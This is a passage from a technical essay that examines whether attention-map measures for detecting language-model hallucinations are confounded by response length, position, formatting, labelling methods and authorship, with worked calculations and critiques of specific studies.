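The position of a step may have influenced the classifier that Zhao and colleagues trained on attribution graphs. Position affects attention maps at a more basic level, because the causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Later tokens therefore divide their attention among more tokens, so a longer text produces a different map even if the model treats every token alike.

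### What the causal mask does by itself

Suppose a head spreads its attention as evenly as the mask allows. Token $i$ then gives $1/i$ to itself and to each earlier token. LLM-Check's attention score uses the logarithms of these self-attention weights, and their average over $n$ tokens is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{1}{i}=-\frac{\log n!}{n}$$

This is −1.51 for 10 tokens and −3.64 for 100. The content of the text plays no part in the calculation. If the hallucinated answers in a dataset happen to be longer than the sound ones, the score will separate them anyway. Other measures change with length too:

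| Measure, for a head with even attention | 10 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average logarithm of self-attention | −1.51 | −3.64 |
| Fifth-largest eigenvalue in LapEigvals | −0.038 | −0.0002 |
| Entropy of the last token's attention | 2.30 | 4.61 |
| Total attention received by the first token | 2.93 | 5.19 |
| Fiedler value | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The Fiedler value stays the same only because of the pattern chosen here. For a head that attends only to the preceding token, the value falls from 0.049 to 0.0005.

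A long prompt weakens the effect of response length, but it also lowers the average logarithm. After a 500-token prompt, the average over the response alone is −6.23 for a 10-token response and −6.31 for a 100-token one. Without the prompt, the 10-token response would average −1.51. Datasets with prompts of varying length need controls for both prompt length and response length.

### Why the first token attracts so much attention

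Early tokens tend to receive more attention even without attention sinks, because more tokens can attend to them. If each token in a 100-token text spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it, the first token receives a total of 5.19, the fiftieth 0.71 and the last 0.01.

Attention sinks add to this advantage. They are usually explained by the softmax, which makes every row of attention weights sum to 1. A head that attends to opening brackets must therefore distribute all its attention even when the text contains none. Spreading that attention over ordinary tokens would add irrelevant material to the hidden state, while putting it on a token with a small value vector adds almost nothing.

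The first token suits this role. All later tokens can attend to it, and because it attends only to itself, its hidden states don't depend on the rest of the text. In models that start every text with the same marker, those states are always identical, so heads can easily learn to find them. On this account, a lot of attention on the sink may only mean that a head wasn't needed at that point, which can happen in both sound and faulty answers.

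Sinks also affect the asymmetry coefficient $G$, which Dahlem and colleagues use to measure how asymmetric a map is. They prove that if every later token gives at least a share $c$ of its attention to the first token, $G$ is at least $c/2$, regardless of the text's length. They conclude that in models like GPT-2, most of the asymmetry comes from the mask and the sinks, and little comes from the content.

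### Rotary encoding and depth

Without information about position, the dot product of a query and a key would be the same wherever the two tokens were. Llama, Qwen, Mistral and many other open models add this information with rotary position encoding. The model splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The rotations affect the dot product only through the difference between the two angles, which depends on the distance between the tokens.

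For a query and key that match perfectly before rotation, a pair that rotates by $\theta$ per token contributes in proportion to $\cos(\theta r)$ at distance $r$. A head with vectors of length 8 would typically have four pairs, with angles of 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 radians per token. If all pairs have the same size, the dot product changes as follows, relative to its value at distance 0:

| Distance in tokens | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 100 |
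|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative dot product | 1 | 0.88 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.39 |

The jump at distance 6 comes from the fastest pair, which has almost completed a full turn. Real heads often have 64 pairs, so the jumps largely average out, and heads tend to attend more to nearby tokens. But training can shape the queries and keys so that a head attends most to tokens at some other distance.

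A preference for nearby tokens lowers conductance, the smallest share of attention that any division of the text cuts. Dahlem and colleagues counted the heads in which some cut between earlier and later tokens had a conductance below 1/5, which never happens when attention is spread evenly. These heads made up 18% to 19% of the total in GPT-2, which learns a separate vector for each position, 45% to 63% in Pythia-160M, a small open model with rotary encoding, and 80% to 82% in the part of Google's Flan-T5 that writes the output. The researchers interpret the share as a sign of how a model encodes position. But the models also differ in their training data, and Flan-T5 has a different overall design. Training the same model twice with different encodings would be a better test.

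Dahlem and colleagues also suggested that rotary encoding might explain an unusual result for Pythia-160M, where $G$ alone distinguished hallucinated from sound answers on one benchmark with an AUROC of 0.82. A model might have to overcome its bias toward recent tokens to retrieve a fact from further back. But in newer models that also use rotary encoding, including Llama-3.1-8B, $G$ scored only 0.54 to 0.65. They accept that the high value is specific to that version of Pythia.

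Early tokens gain influence as the number of layers grows, because long chains of attention tend to end at the first token. If every layer attends evenly, the share of attention that leads from the last of 100 tokens back to the first is 1% after one layer, 5% after two, 28% after four and 98% after twelve. The shift is slower in real models, because each layer adds its output to the hidden state instead of replacing it. Early tokens can still strongly influence later layers for reasons unrelated to their content. A preference for nearby tokens can offset this, to a degree that varies between models and heads.

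### Length alone as a hallucination detector

These effects bias a detector only if length or position varies with the label. Dahlem and colleagues found that length often does. They used only the number of tokens in each response to detect hallucinations among 300 answers from each of three benchmarks. The AUROC was 0.96 on HaluEval, 0.74 on MedHallu (a set of medical questions) and 0.56 on TruthfulQA.

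On HaluEval, only a few percent of the shortest quarter of answers were hallucinated, compared with about 99% of the longest quarter. The benchmark supplies both the hallucinated and the correct answers, and Dahlem and colleagues ran them through their models by forced scoring. The difference in length therefore comes from how the dataset's creators obtained the answers, not from anything that happened inside the models.

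### How length-controlled AUROC works

To remove the effect of length, Dahlem and colleagues compare only answers of similar length. They sort the answers by length and divide them into bins of equal size. They use the smallest number of bins for which every bin contains at least 25 pairs of a hallucinated and a sound answer, and for which the rank correlation between score and length within each bin stays below 0.10 in size. Within each bin, they fit a straight line that predicts the score from the length and keep only the residual, the difference between the actual and the predicted score. They then compute an AUROC for each bin from the residuals and take a weighted average:

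$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\mathrm{LC}}=\sum_b w_b\,\mathrm{AUROC}_b,\qquad w_b=\frac{n_b^{+}n_b^{-}}{\sum_{b'}n_{b'}^{+}n_{b'}^{-}}$$

where $n_b^{+}$ and $n_b^{-}$ are the numbers of hallucinated and sound answers in bin $b$.

Suppose 10 out of 100 answers with 10 tokens each are hallucinated, and 90 out of 100 answers with 50 tokens each are hallucinated. A detector that scores answers only by their token count has a raw AUROC of 0.90. But it gives answers of the same length the same score, so its length-controlled AUROC is 0.5.

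The weights matter a lot on HaluEval because a bin in which 99% of the answers are hallucinated contains about one twenty-fifth as many mixed pairs as an evenly divided bin of the same size. The length-controlled result therefore comes mostly from medium-length answers, where both kinds occur. Dahlem and colleagues warn that this makes their HaluEval figures the most confounded of the three.

The researchers also use the labels to choose each measure's direction. Either a high or a low value might indicate hallucination, so they report the AUROC or 1 minus the AUROC, whichever is larger. No measure can then score below 0.5, and one unrelated to the label will usually score slightly above it, averaging about 0.52 with 300 hallucinated and 300 sound answers. The reported values show how much signal a measure contains, but a working detector would need labelled examples to determine the direction.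 Dahlem and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 would be enough.

### What remained after length control

Controlling for length lowered the raw scores by up to 0.28. Dahlem and colleagues report that their capacity measures, which describe how well a map connects the parts of a text, still scored between 0.62 and 0.84. The three measures are the average conductance of the best-connected quarter of heads, the same average for the worst-connected quarter, and the variation in the second singular value $\sigma_2$, which is close to 1 when a cut severs very little attention.

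The range of 0.62 to 0.84 covers only the better results. Three measures, three benchmarks and five sets of attention maps give 45 scores. Only 15 of them reach 0.62, and 11 of those are on HaluEval. The table gives the highest of the three scores in each case, along with the raw AUROC of length alone.

| Attention maps | HaluEval | MedHallu | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
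| BERT | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Flan-T5, attention to the input | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Flan-T5, attention within the output | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Length alone, without control | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.56 |

The best scores average 0.73 on HaluEval, 0.62 on MedHallu and 0.58 on TruthfulQA. Length alone also predicts the label best on HaluEval and worst on TruthfulQA. The control may not have removed all of the effect of length, or the HaluEval answers may differ in other ways that correlate with length, such as phrasing. Two measures of connectivity also scored between 0.66 and 0.79 on HaluEval in five newer models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, so the signal isn't limited to small, old models. But HaluEval is also the benchmark with the largest difference in length.

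Some measures need a control for response length more than others. On HaluEval with Pythia-160M, conductance lost 0.13 with the control, measures from hidden states lost about 0.09, and the entropy of the model's next-token predictions lost nothing. An average over tokens becomes more stable as a text gets longer, whereas a quantity computed from the whole attention matrix changes with the matrix's size.

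### Opposite signs on two benchmarks

Dahlem and colleagues found that hallucinated answers had unusually low conductance on HaluEval and unusually high conductance on MedHallu. On average, 47.5% of the hallucinated answers from HaluEval were in the lowest third of conductance values, and 45.1% of those from MedHallu were in the highest third. Each share would be a third if conductance were unrelated to hallucination. In Pythia-160M, the difference in conductance between hallucinated and sound answers had a Cohen's d of −2.6 on HaluEval and +0.3 on MedHallu.

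They interpret this as two kinds of failure. On HaluEval, attention gets stuck in a bottleneck and misses relevant context, and on MedHallu it spreads too thinly. Their theory doesn't predict this reversal, although they say it does. It establishes only that different attention patterns can have high or low conductance, not which benchmark should show which, so the opposite result would have fitted equally well.

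Response length offers a simpler explanation. Hallucinated answers tend to be longer on HaluEval (a correlation of +0.70 between length and hallucination) and shorter on MedHallu (−0.21). In a head that attends mainly to nearby tokens, conductance falls as the text gets longer. If Pythia has enough heads of this kind, length alone would lower the conductance of hallucinated answers on HaluEval and raise it on MedHallu, with a much stronger effect on HaluEval. Dahlem and colleagues found this pattern in their values of d, which they calculated from conductance without adjusting for length.

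The length-controlled scores are inconclusive because each is the larger of the AUROC and its complement, which hides the direction of the association. Consistency across length bins is better evidence, but the direction was the same in every bin for only 7 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. Dahlem and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to noisy estimates of conductance in short texts.

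The bottleneck interpretation has another problem. If hallucinated answers on HaluEval concentrated attention on a few tokens, their attention entropy should be lower. But average entropy hardly differed between hallucinated and non-hallucinated answers (d = 0.04), although the difference in conductance was very large. Dahlem and colleagues take this as evidence that conductance captures something entropy misses. That is a fair conclusion, but the result doesn't support their reading of low conductance as over-concentration.

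### A comparison with random maps

Conductance could be low because of the particular connections between tokens, or because some tokens receive much more attention than others. To separate these explanations, Dahlem and colleagues compared each answer's map with random maps in which every token receives the same total attention as in the original. They calculated how many standard deviations the original's conductance was from the average of its random versions, and tested whether this adjusted value still distinguished hallucinated from sound answers. They did the same for $\sigma_2$.

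| Measure | AUROC after adjustment |
|---|---|
| Conductance | 0.51 to 0.57 |
| Second singular value $\sigma_2$ | 0.72 to 0.80 |

Once the amount of attention received was held constant, conductance was barely better than chance. Most of its signal evidently came from which tokens receive attention, which LapEigvals and SinkProbe measure directly from the columns of the attention matrix. When attention is spread uniformly, early tokens still receive larger totals than late ones, so these totals depend on position and length as well as content.

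The result for $\sigma_2$ is more interesting because it shows that the pattern of connections contains information beyond those totals. It's somewhat surprising that the two measures differ so much here, since their unadjusted values in Pythia-160M were almost perfectly correlated (−0.99). Noise may explain part of the difference, because the researchers can only estimate conductance. They report that the contrast between the measures didn't vary significantly between quarters of the data grouped by length, which makes length a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

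An earlier comparison set each answer's attention map against 50 random maps that matched its entropy rather than the attention each token receives. In that comparison, conductance's AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.75 in GPT-2 and from 0.69 to 0.77 in BERT. Whether conductance appears to measure something new therefore depends on what the random maps hold constant.

### Length bias in the labels

The labels may also depend on length. Many studies have labelled answers with ROUGE, which scores the overlap of words between an answer and a reference. If the reference is "Paris" and the model answers "The capital of France is Paris", the answer contains the whole reference, but only one of its six words is in the reference. The most common version of ROUGE combines these two proportions into a score of 0.29. With a threshold of 0.3, which some studies use, this correct answer counts as a hallucination,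 while "Paris" alone would score 1.

*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) proves that labelling errors are more harmful when both the errors and a detector's score depend on response length. Such errors can systematically raise or lower the AUROC and change which detector appears best, whereas errors independent of the score only push the AUROC towards 0.5. The same applies to any other property that affects both the errors and the score.

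The study then compared eight detection methods under seven ways of labelling answers, using four datasets and four models. Simple counts of tokens or characters did about as well as the established methods when the labels came from word overlap or similar measures, but ranked last when another language model judged the answers. In a check on 450 answers, the labels from language-model judges matched those of human annotators most closely.

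In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), a group that includes the developers of LapEigvals, found a similar problem with ROUGE. Repeating sentences in a model's answers without changing the facts raised the measured AUROC under ROUGE labels from 0.852 to 0.964 on NQ-Open. For the perplexity detector, switching from ROUGE to a language-model judge lowered the AUROC on the same questions from 0.852 to 0.584.

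A better label doesn't remove the effect of length. When GPT-4o-mini judged the answers, the length of a single answer still detected hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.73 across two models and three sets of questions. EigenScore's correlation with length was 0.83 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.89 in Mistral-7B. Janiak and colleagues suggest that wrong answers run longer because the model elaborates to keep a false claim coherent and one error leads to others.

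This conflicts less than it seems to with the comparison by Santilli and colleagues, in which length came last, because a method can come last and still beat chance. Janiak and colleagues also found that length was the weakest method they tested for Llama-3.1-8B under the judge's labels, with an average of 0.67 compared with 0.77 for semantic entropy. For Mistral-7B, length did better than two of the established methods.

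LapEigvals and HalluZig use GPT-4o-mini labels for their question-answering results, so those results are less exposed to ROUGE's bias. They are just as exposed to real differences in length between right and wrong answers.

### Length as a genuine sign of error

A defender of these detectors could reply that length is also a useful signal. A model that has difficulty with a problem may try several approaches, check its work and start again. The same difficulty makes its solution both longer and more likely to be wrong.

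There is good evidence that length can be informative in this way. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that length alone predicted errors on MATH-500 with an AUROC of 0.838 to 0.929 across eight models. The effect didn't require reasoning training, since the average AUROC was 0.872 for models with it and 0.878 for models without it. Here the models wrote the solutions themselves, so the difference in length wasn't an artefact of how someone had assembled the answers. But length also transferred worst of all the signals in the study. Its AUROC fell by between 0.079 and 0.220 on a benchmark it hadn't been fitted to.

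In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) measured how much several methods depend on response length. They averaged results over three reasoning models and four benchmarks, first for all answers together and then within ten groups of similar length.

| Method | All answers | Similar length |
|---|---|---|
| Response length | 0.686 | 0.524 |
| TokUR, which reruns the model with slightly altered weights | 0.696 | 0.602 |
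| Average entropy of next-token predictions | 0.673 | 0.658 |
| U-Lens, their own method | 0.711 | 0.693 |

TokUR looks better than average entropy until response length is controlled for, after which average entropy is clearly better. Without that control, length alone does nearly as well as TokUR. None of the methods in the table uses attention maps, but the comparison shows that controlling for length can reverse a ranking of detectors and can still leave a useful signal.

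Whether controlling for length removes true signal depends on why the lengths differ. HaluEval supplies the answers, so their lengths are unrelated to the model that processes them, and the control removes only a confound. But length can also be part of the process under study. Suppose a model adds a 50-token check whenever it is unsure, and an attention measure responds to these checks. Answers of the same length will mostly contain the same number of checks, so the measure will hardly vary within a length bin. Its length-controlled AUROC will be close to 0.5, even though it detects a real sign of uncertainty.

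The same thing can happen when comparing reasoning with guessing. In the egg problem, a model that reasons may write "3 × 12 = 36, and 36 − 4 = 32", while one that guesses may write only "32". Matching answers by length would limit the comparison to unusual cases, such as guesses with long explanations and reasoning with no written steps.

Whether to discard length also depends on the purpose. Someone who only wants to catch wrong answers has no reason to discard it, provided it keeps predicting errors on new data. But the claim about attention maps is that their shape contains information about how the model produced its answer. If a map feature predicts errors only because it varies with length, counting tokens would work just as well, even if the link between length and errors is real. A fair test would measure how much adding the map improves a classifier that uses length alone.

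Hard problems need longer solutions and produce more errors, so a measure may separate hard questions from easy ones without indicating how the model handled either. Comparing several solutions to the same problem would hold difficulty constant while letting length vary. To test the effect of length alone, Braun and colleagues kept the question and answer fixed and padded the reasoning with irrelevant text. If a measure changes under such padding, it responds at least partly to the amount of text.

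## How formatting, prompt structure and authorship shape the map

Two texts of the same length and content can produce different attention maps if their layout differs. Punctuation, line breaks, lists and repeated phrases leave visible patterns in the maps, and a change of author can too.

### Separators, line breaks and chat templates

BERT's input has a special separator token after each segment of text. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages through the model, each with two separators and at most 128 tokens. More than half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 went to the separators. If attention were spread evenly, two tokens out of 128 would get about 1.6%.

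Clark and colleagues suggested that a head attends to a separator when the head's function does not apply. In one head, for example, direct objects attended to their verbs, while words other than nouns mostly attended to a separator. Gradients also indicated that, from layer 5 on, changing the attention to separators would hardly change the output. Clark and colleagues doubted that the separators collected a summary of their segment for other tokens to use, because the separators gave over 90% of their own attention to themselves and each other.

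In other models, a large weight on a marker may mean that the marker carries information, so it would be a mistake to assume that such attention is always uninformative. Chat models receive each message inside a chat template, which wraps it in special tokens and gives it a role, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) examines an image generator that uses such a template. The template tokens received 76% of the attention from the image to the text, and the researchers conclude that these tokens store the meaning of the prompt. The share could be quite different in a model that writes text.

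The effect also varies with the kind of text and the way researchers measure it. BERT gave its special tokens very little attention when it processed program code, according to *An Exploratory Study on Code Attention in BERT* (2022). *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) describes a method that accounts for the size of the attended vectors, which lowers the special tokens' share.

A prompt's layout can change the model's answer as well as its attention map. Liu, Li and Xu (2026), in *Think in Sentences*, added a marker after every sentence in a prompt's worked examples. This raised Qwen2-7B's accuracy on GSM8K from 73.9% to 81.7%, and they infer from attention maps that the markers capture more information than ordinary tokens. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed only the character between worked examples. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice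 exam questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 52.0% with a line break and 33.7% with an ampersand.

In another test, the model had to look up an entry in a list. Using a line break instead of a space raised the "attention score" of the correct entry by 25%. Su and colleagues calculated this score by removing parts of the input and measuring the effect on the output, so it measures influence rather than attention weights.

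These results make layout a possible confound. If some prompts in a dataset use line breaks and others don't, a map feature may predict correct answers only because it responds to line breaks.

### Repeated text and induction heads

Induction heads, which Noël disabled in his ablation, attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. If a text contains "Ice melts" and later "Ice" again, an induction head attends from the second "Ice" to "melts", which makes "melts" a more likely next word.

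This takes two layers, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains. In the first, a head that attends to the preceding token copies information about "Ice" into the hidden state of "melts". In the second, the query of the new "Ice" matches that information, so the induction head attends to "melts". The mechanism is more complex in larger models, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that the core principle is the same.

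When a text of $N$ tokens appears twice in a row, these links form a stripe parallel to the diagonal of the attention matrix. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) measures the stripe with an induction score:

$$I=\frac{A_{N+1,2}+A_{N+2,3}+\dots+A_{2N-1,N}}{N-1}$$

where $A_{i,j}$ is the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$. For "Ice melts in spring" written twice, $N$ is 4, and the score averages the links from positions 5, 6 and 7 to positions 2, 3 and 4. If their weights are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the score is 0.7. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) computes such scores on repeated sequences of random tokens. A strong stripe can therefore appear in a text that contains nothing to reason about.

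Solutions often repeat parts of the question or of earlier steps, and the exact wording affects the attention map. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) finds that induction heads in Llama-2-7B attend to a repeated item most strongly when the surface form matches. A paraphrase with the same logic may therefore leave a fainter stripe on the map. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) shows that some heads attend to the end of the next word instead of its first token, so the stripe can shift where words consist of several tokens.

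Repetition in a text can change the summary measures considerably, even when a head follows the same rule throughout. Suppose an induction head puts all its attention on the first token whenever it finds no match. In a text of 100 different tokens, its attention graph is a star with a Fiedler value of 0.5. If the second 50 tokens repeat the first 50, nearly all of them attend to their matches instead, and the Fiedler value falls to about 0.10. The average attention to the first token falls from 1 to 0.5. On Noël's reading of the Fiedler value, the repetitive text would look much less connected.

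### Blocks from lists and answer options

A head that mostly attends within the current item of a list produces a row of blocks along the diagonal. Worked examples and answer options can have the same effect. Suppose a question has four answer options of 10 tokens each. Tokens in the first option attend only within it, and every later token gives 80% of its attention to its own option and spreads the rest evenly over the earlier ones. A cut between the second and third options has a conductance of 0.09, compared with 0.52 if attention were even throughout. Dahlem and colleagues would count this as a bottleneck, but the format of the question is enough to explain it.

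Models plausibly track such formats. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) lists a learned feature that responds to colons, bullets and line breaks used to introduce or separate items.

An attention pattern can also fit both a meaningful relation and a simple positional rule. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) looked for heads that connect verbs to their subjects and found candidates with diagonal maps. Because related words are often close together in English, these heads were hard to distinguish from heads that attend to the next or previous token.

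To address this problem, Clark and colleagues compared attention heads with a rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance. The best head for direct objects found the right verb 86.8% of the time, compared with 40.0% for the best such rule. For nouns that modify other nouns, however, the best head scored 70.4% and the rule 70.2%, so the head's score would be misleading without the comparison.

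### The sawtooth in "SLASH the Sink"

The same ambiguity arises when researchers ask a model questions about a graph, such as a network of numbered nodes, that the prompt describes as a list of edges like (0,1). In *SLASH the Sink*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that some heads in the middle layers of Llama and Qwen models show a "sawtooth" pattern. Attention reaches back to the first edge with the current source node (the first number in the pair) and starts afresh with the next source, which produces a row of triangles along the diagonal of the attention map. They call this direct evidence that the model reconstructs the graph's topology.

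Liu and colleagues sorted the edges by source before they looked for the pattern. For example, the list (0,1) (2,3) (0,3) became (0,1) (0,3) (2,3). They then compared the attention with a matrix that has a 1 wherever two tokens belong to edges with the same source. After sorting, the 1s form solid blocks, so a head that tracks sections of the list would match the matrix too.

Nearby tokens also mostly belong to the same block. If each source has 20 tokens of edges and a head attends evenly to the current token and the four before it, 90% of its attention falls within the right block. Liu and colleagues noticed that a mostly diagonal map could score well in a simpler comparison, so they chose a procedure favouring heads that fill the whole block. This rules out attention to nearby tokens alone as the explanation, but a head that recognises a repeated source number could still fill the block.

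The comparison matrix also leaves out much of the graph, because it ignores the second number in every pair. For example, the edges (0,1) (0,2) (1,2) form a loop and the edges (0,1) (0,2) (1,3) don't, but both lists have two edges from node 0 and one from node 1, so their matrices are the same. One task in the study is to determine whether a graph contains a loop, and a perfect match with this matrix isn't enough to determine that.

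In the second half of the study, Liu and colleagues intervened in layers that contain sawtooth heads. They reduced the attention on the first token and distributed the difference over all other tokens, in proportion to their existing weights. Qwen3-8B's accuracy at detecting loops rose from 39.5% to 90.5%. With unsorted edges it rose from 31.5% to 84.3%, and they conclude that the heads don't merely detect a pattern that sorting creates.

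That conclusion goes further than the results. They report accuracy for unsorted prompts, but don't say whether the sawtooth remains. They also changed every head in the chosen layers. When they changed only the selected heads, Qwen3-8B's accuracy at detecting loops fell to 14.3%, though Llama-3.1-8B's rose slightly. So the gain for Qwen3-8B can't be credited to the sawtooth heads alone. The intervention strengthens all attention to tokens other than the first, whether that attention follows the graph or the list.

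Some of the other gains may have little to do with graphs. On yes-or-no questions about whether a molecule can enter the brain, the intervention raised Qwen3-8B's score from 6.0% to 43.0%. Three other models, including one that specialises in molecules, scored exactly 43.0% without it. This would happen if they all gave the same answer to every question.

### Which edit would tell the list from the graph

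In *Lost in Serialization*, Herbst, Karbevska and colleagues (2025) separately changed a graph's node names, edge order and notation. Shuffling a sorted edge list leaves the graph unchanged but separates edges with the same source. Shuffling lowered accuracy more for models specially trained on graph problems than for the others.

In one task, the model had to divide the nodes into two groups, and the benchmark's correct solution always put the low numbers in one group and the high numbers in the other. The specially trained models did worse when renumbering the nodes broke this pattern, which showed that they had relied on it as a shortcut. Herbst and colleagues measured accuracy rather than attention, but researchers could use the same edits to test the sawtooth.

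A natural first test is to shuffle the edges. If a head still links edges from the same source when they are far apart, it does more than follow sections of the list. It might still only match repeated numbers, so a second test should change the graph but leave the relevant numbers alone. In (0,1) (1,2) (2,3), the middle edge connects the outer two. Replacing it with (1,4) disconnects the outer edges without changing their numbers, their positions or the source of any edge.

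| What the head follows | After shuffling the edges | Between (0,1) and (2,3) after the middle edge changes |
|---|---|---|
| Sections of the list | Stays with neighbouring edges | Little change |
| Repeated numbers | Finds edges that share a number | Little change |
| Connections in the graph | Finds connected edges | Link weakens |

Losing the link to the middle edge would raise the other attention weights in the row, so the second comparison should use the scores before the softmax.

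There is some evidence that models can ignore connections. Guan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Mechanisms Perspective*, trained Llama-2-7B to classify nodes from a description of their neighbourhood, then swapped the second-level neighbours between branches. Accuracy barely changed on two of four datasets (from 78.6% to 78.5% and from 83.7% to 83.6%), but fell from 44.9% to 39.8% on a third and from 80.9% to 79.2% on the fourth.

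Attention between nodes depended mainly on their position in the sequence, often rising sharply for the last few, and central nodes received less than their role in the graph would suggest. Attention from the ordinary text to the nodes matched the graph's structure better. The result shows that a model can do well on a graph dataset without using all of the graph's connections. It doesn't refute the sawtooth, because the task was different and the model received the nodes in a special format.

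### Shortcut cues in structured knowledge

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge*, give the model a question about films and a list of facts such as "Conspiracy release_year 2001". Their core cues are the facts on the shortest path from the question to the correct answer. Structural shortcut reliance (SSR) is the share of attention on these facts minus the share on the rest, averaged over heads, layers and answer tokens. They expect SSR to be high when the model hallucinates, because it attends too little to the wider context.

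"Shortcut" is an odd word for this when the question is simple. If someone asks when *Conspiracy* came out, the model needs only the line with the release year, so a high SSR may mean that it found the right evidence.

SSR was indeed higher for hallucinated answers, and the difference was statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 answers from Llama-2-7B. But its correlation with the hallucination label was only 0.05 in magnitude. SSR alone detected hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.55 for Llama-2-7B and 0.51 for Qwen2.5-7B, barely better than chance. A measure of how closely the answer's hidden states resemble those of the supporting facts scored 0.63 for both models. A classifier using both measures scored 0.83 for Llama and 0.85 for Qwen, so most of the performance depends on combining them.

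The high-risk pattern also changed with the task. For questions that need one fact, hallucinations were most common (22.2%) when SSR and the hidden-state measure were both low. For questions that need two facts, they were most common (54.4%) when SSR was high and the hidden-state measure was low. Li and colleagues acknowledge that attention patterns vary with the task and that their analysis is only correlational.

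The structure of the prompt may account for part of the signal. SSR adds up the attention on all core facts, so it depends on how many there are. If attention is spread evenly over 20 facts of equal length, SSR is −0.9 when one of them is a core fact and 0 when ten are. Questions with several correct answers tend to have more core facts and may also be harder to answer completely.

To test the effect of order, Li and colleagues shuffled the other facts but left the core facts in place. SSR's ranking of the answers hardly changed (a correlation of 0.88), so the order of the other facts matters little. The experiment didn't test the position of the core facts, which could be done by moving them to the beginning, middle and end of the list.

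### Who wrote the answer

The model wrote its own answers in that study. Many other studies use forced scoring, with answers that people or other models wrote. Human and model answers often differ in vocabulary, punctuation, layout and repetition, all of which can change the map. If authorship varies with the label, as in Noël's original set of proofs, a detector can separate right from wrong answers by their style.

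The texts also differ in the probability the model assigns them. A model that always picks its most probable next token may give each token of its answer a probability of 0.9, so a 20-token answer has a probability of about 0.12. If each token of a person's 20-token answer to the same question has a probability of 0.5, the whole answer has a probability of about one in a million, and the model would almost never write it, even if it is correct.

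This affects the hidden states as well as the score. Suppose the model would begin its solution to the egg problem with "3 × 12", but the supplied solution begins with "32 eggs are left". Just before the first number, the model's hidden state favours "3". After that number, the model is processing an answer it didn't generate, and it may attend back to the question to interpret that answer. The resulting map can reflect the mismatch with the model's own prediction, or a check of the answer against the question.

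Forced scoring reproduces a model's original attention maps, apart from small numerical differences, if researchers feed the model's own answer back with the same prompt and template. It is misleading when the answer comes from elsewhere or the original prompt is missing.

Reasoning and guessing are ways of producing an answer, so a model that only reads someone else's answer has done neither. Its attention maps may still help detect errors in the text. To separate the effects of errors from those of authorship, a dataset needs correct and incorrect answers from each author, in similar formats. Researchers studying how a model reaches its answers need to have the model generate them.

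### One question in two formats

A small crossed design can separate the effect of layout from the effect of available information. One variant of the egg problem could be: "Sam has 3 full boxes of eggs and 3 pans. Each box holds 14 eggs. Sam breaks 4 eggs. How many whole eggs are left?" The answer is 3 × 14 − 4 = 38. Changing "Each box" to "Each pan" removes a fact needed to solve the problem but keeps the numbers and almost all the words. Both "box" and "pan" refer back to nouns in the first sentence, which limits differences caused by word repetition.

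Each version appears once as prose and once as a list, with every sentence on its own line after a hyphen. This gives four prompts. The measurements come from the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, so differences between the answers can't affect them. Invented results for one head might look like this:

| Measure | Prose, with fact | Prose, without fact | List, with fact | List, without fact |
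|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention on separators | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Attention on the sentence with "14" | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Fiedler value | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Changing the format from prose to a list raises attention on the separators by 0.20, whether or not the text contains the needed fact. In both formats, attention on the sentence with "14" is 0.15 higher when that sentence contains the needed fact.

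Including the needed fact raises the Fiedler value by 0.10 in the list but makes no difference in prose. A researcher who tested only lists might conclude that the Fiedler value detects missing information in general.

A researcher who compared only the first and last columns would find a difference of 0.22 in attention on separators and might attribute it to the missing fact, although 0.20 of it comes from the format. The list also has a few more tokens, so the experiment should include a prose version padded to the same length. It would need many questions, because one pair of words can have effects of its own.

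An effect of information shows that the map depends on whether the prompt includes the needed fact, but not that the model reasons from that fact. The model's answers provide a further check, because without the fact, the prompt doesn't determine how many eggs are left, and the model should say so. If it still answers 38, it has probably combined the numbers regardless of what they describe. It could get the right answer to the original question in the same way.

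## Whether the attended tokens cause the answer

In the invented egg results, a head attended more to the sentence with "14" when that sentence contained the needed fact. The head may still not have influenced the answer.

### When the smaller weight contributes more

A head passes its weighted sum of value vectors through an output matrix. These operations are linear, so the head's output for token $i$ is a sum with one term per token:

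$$y_i=\sum_j\alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j),\qquad f(x)=(xW^V+b^V)\,W^O$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight, $x_j$ is the hidden state of token $j$, $W^V$ and $b^V$ produce the value vector, and $W^O$ is the output matrix. Token $j$ contributes $\alpha_{ij}f(x_j)$, which can be tiny even when $\alpha_{ij}$ is large.

In "Ice melts in spring", "melts" gives 0.75 of its attention to "Ice" and 0.25 to itself. Suppose that $f(x)$ has two components:

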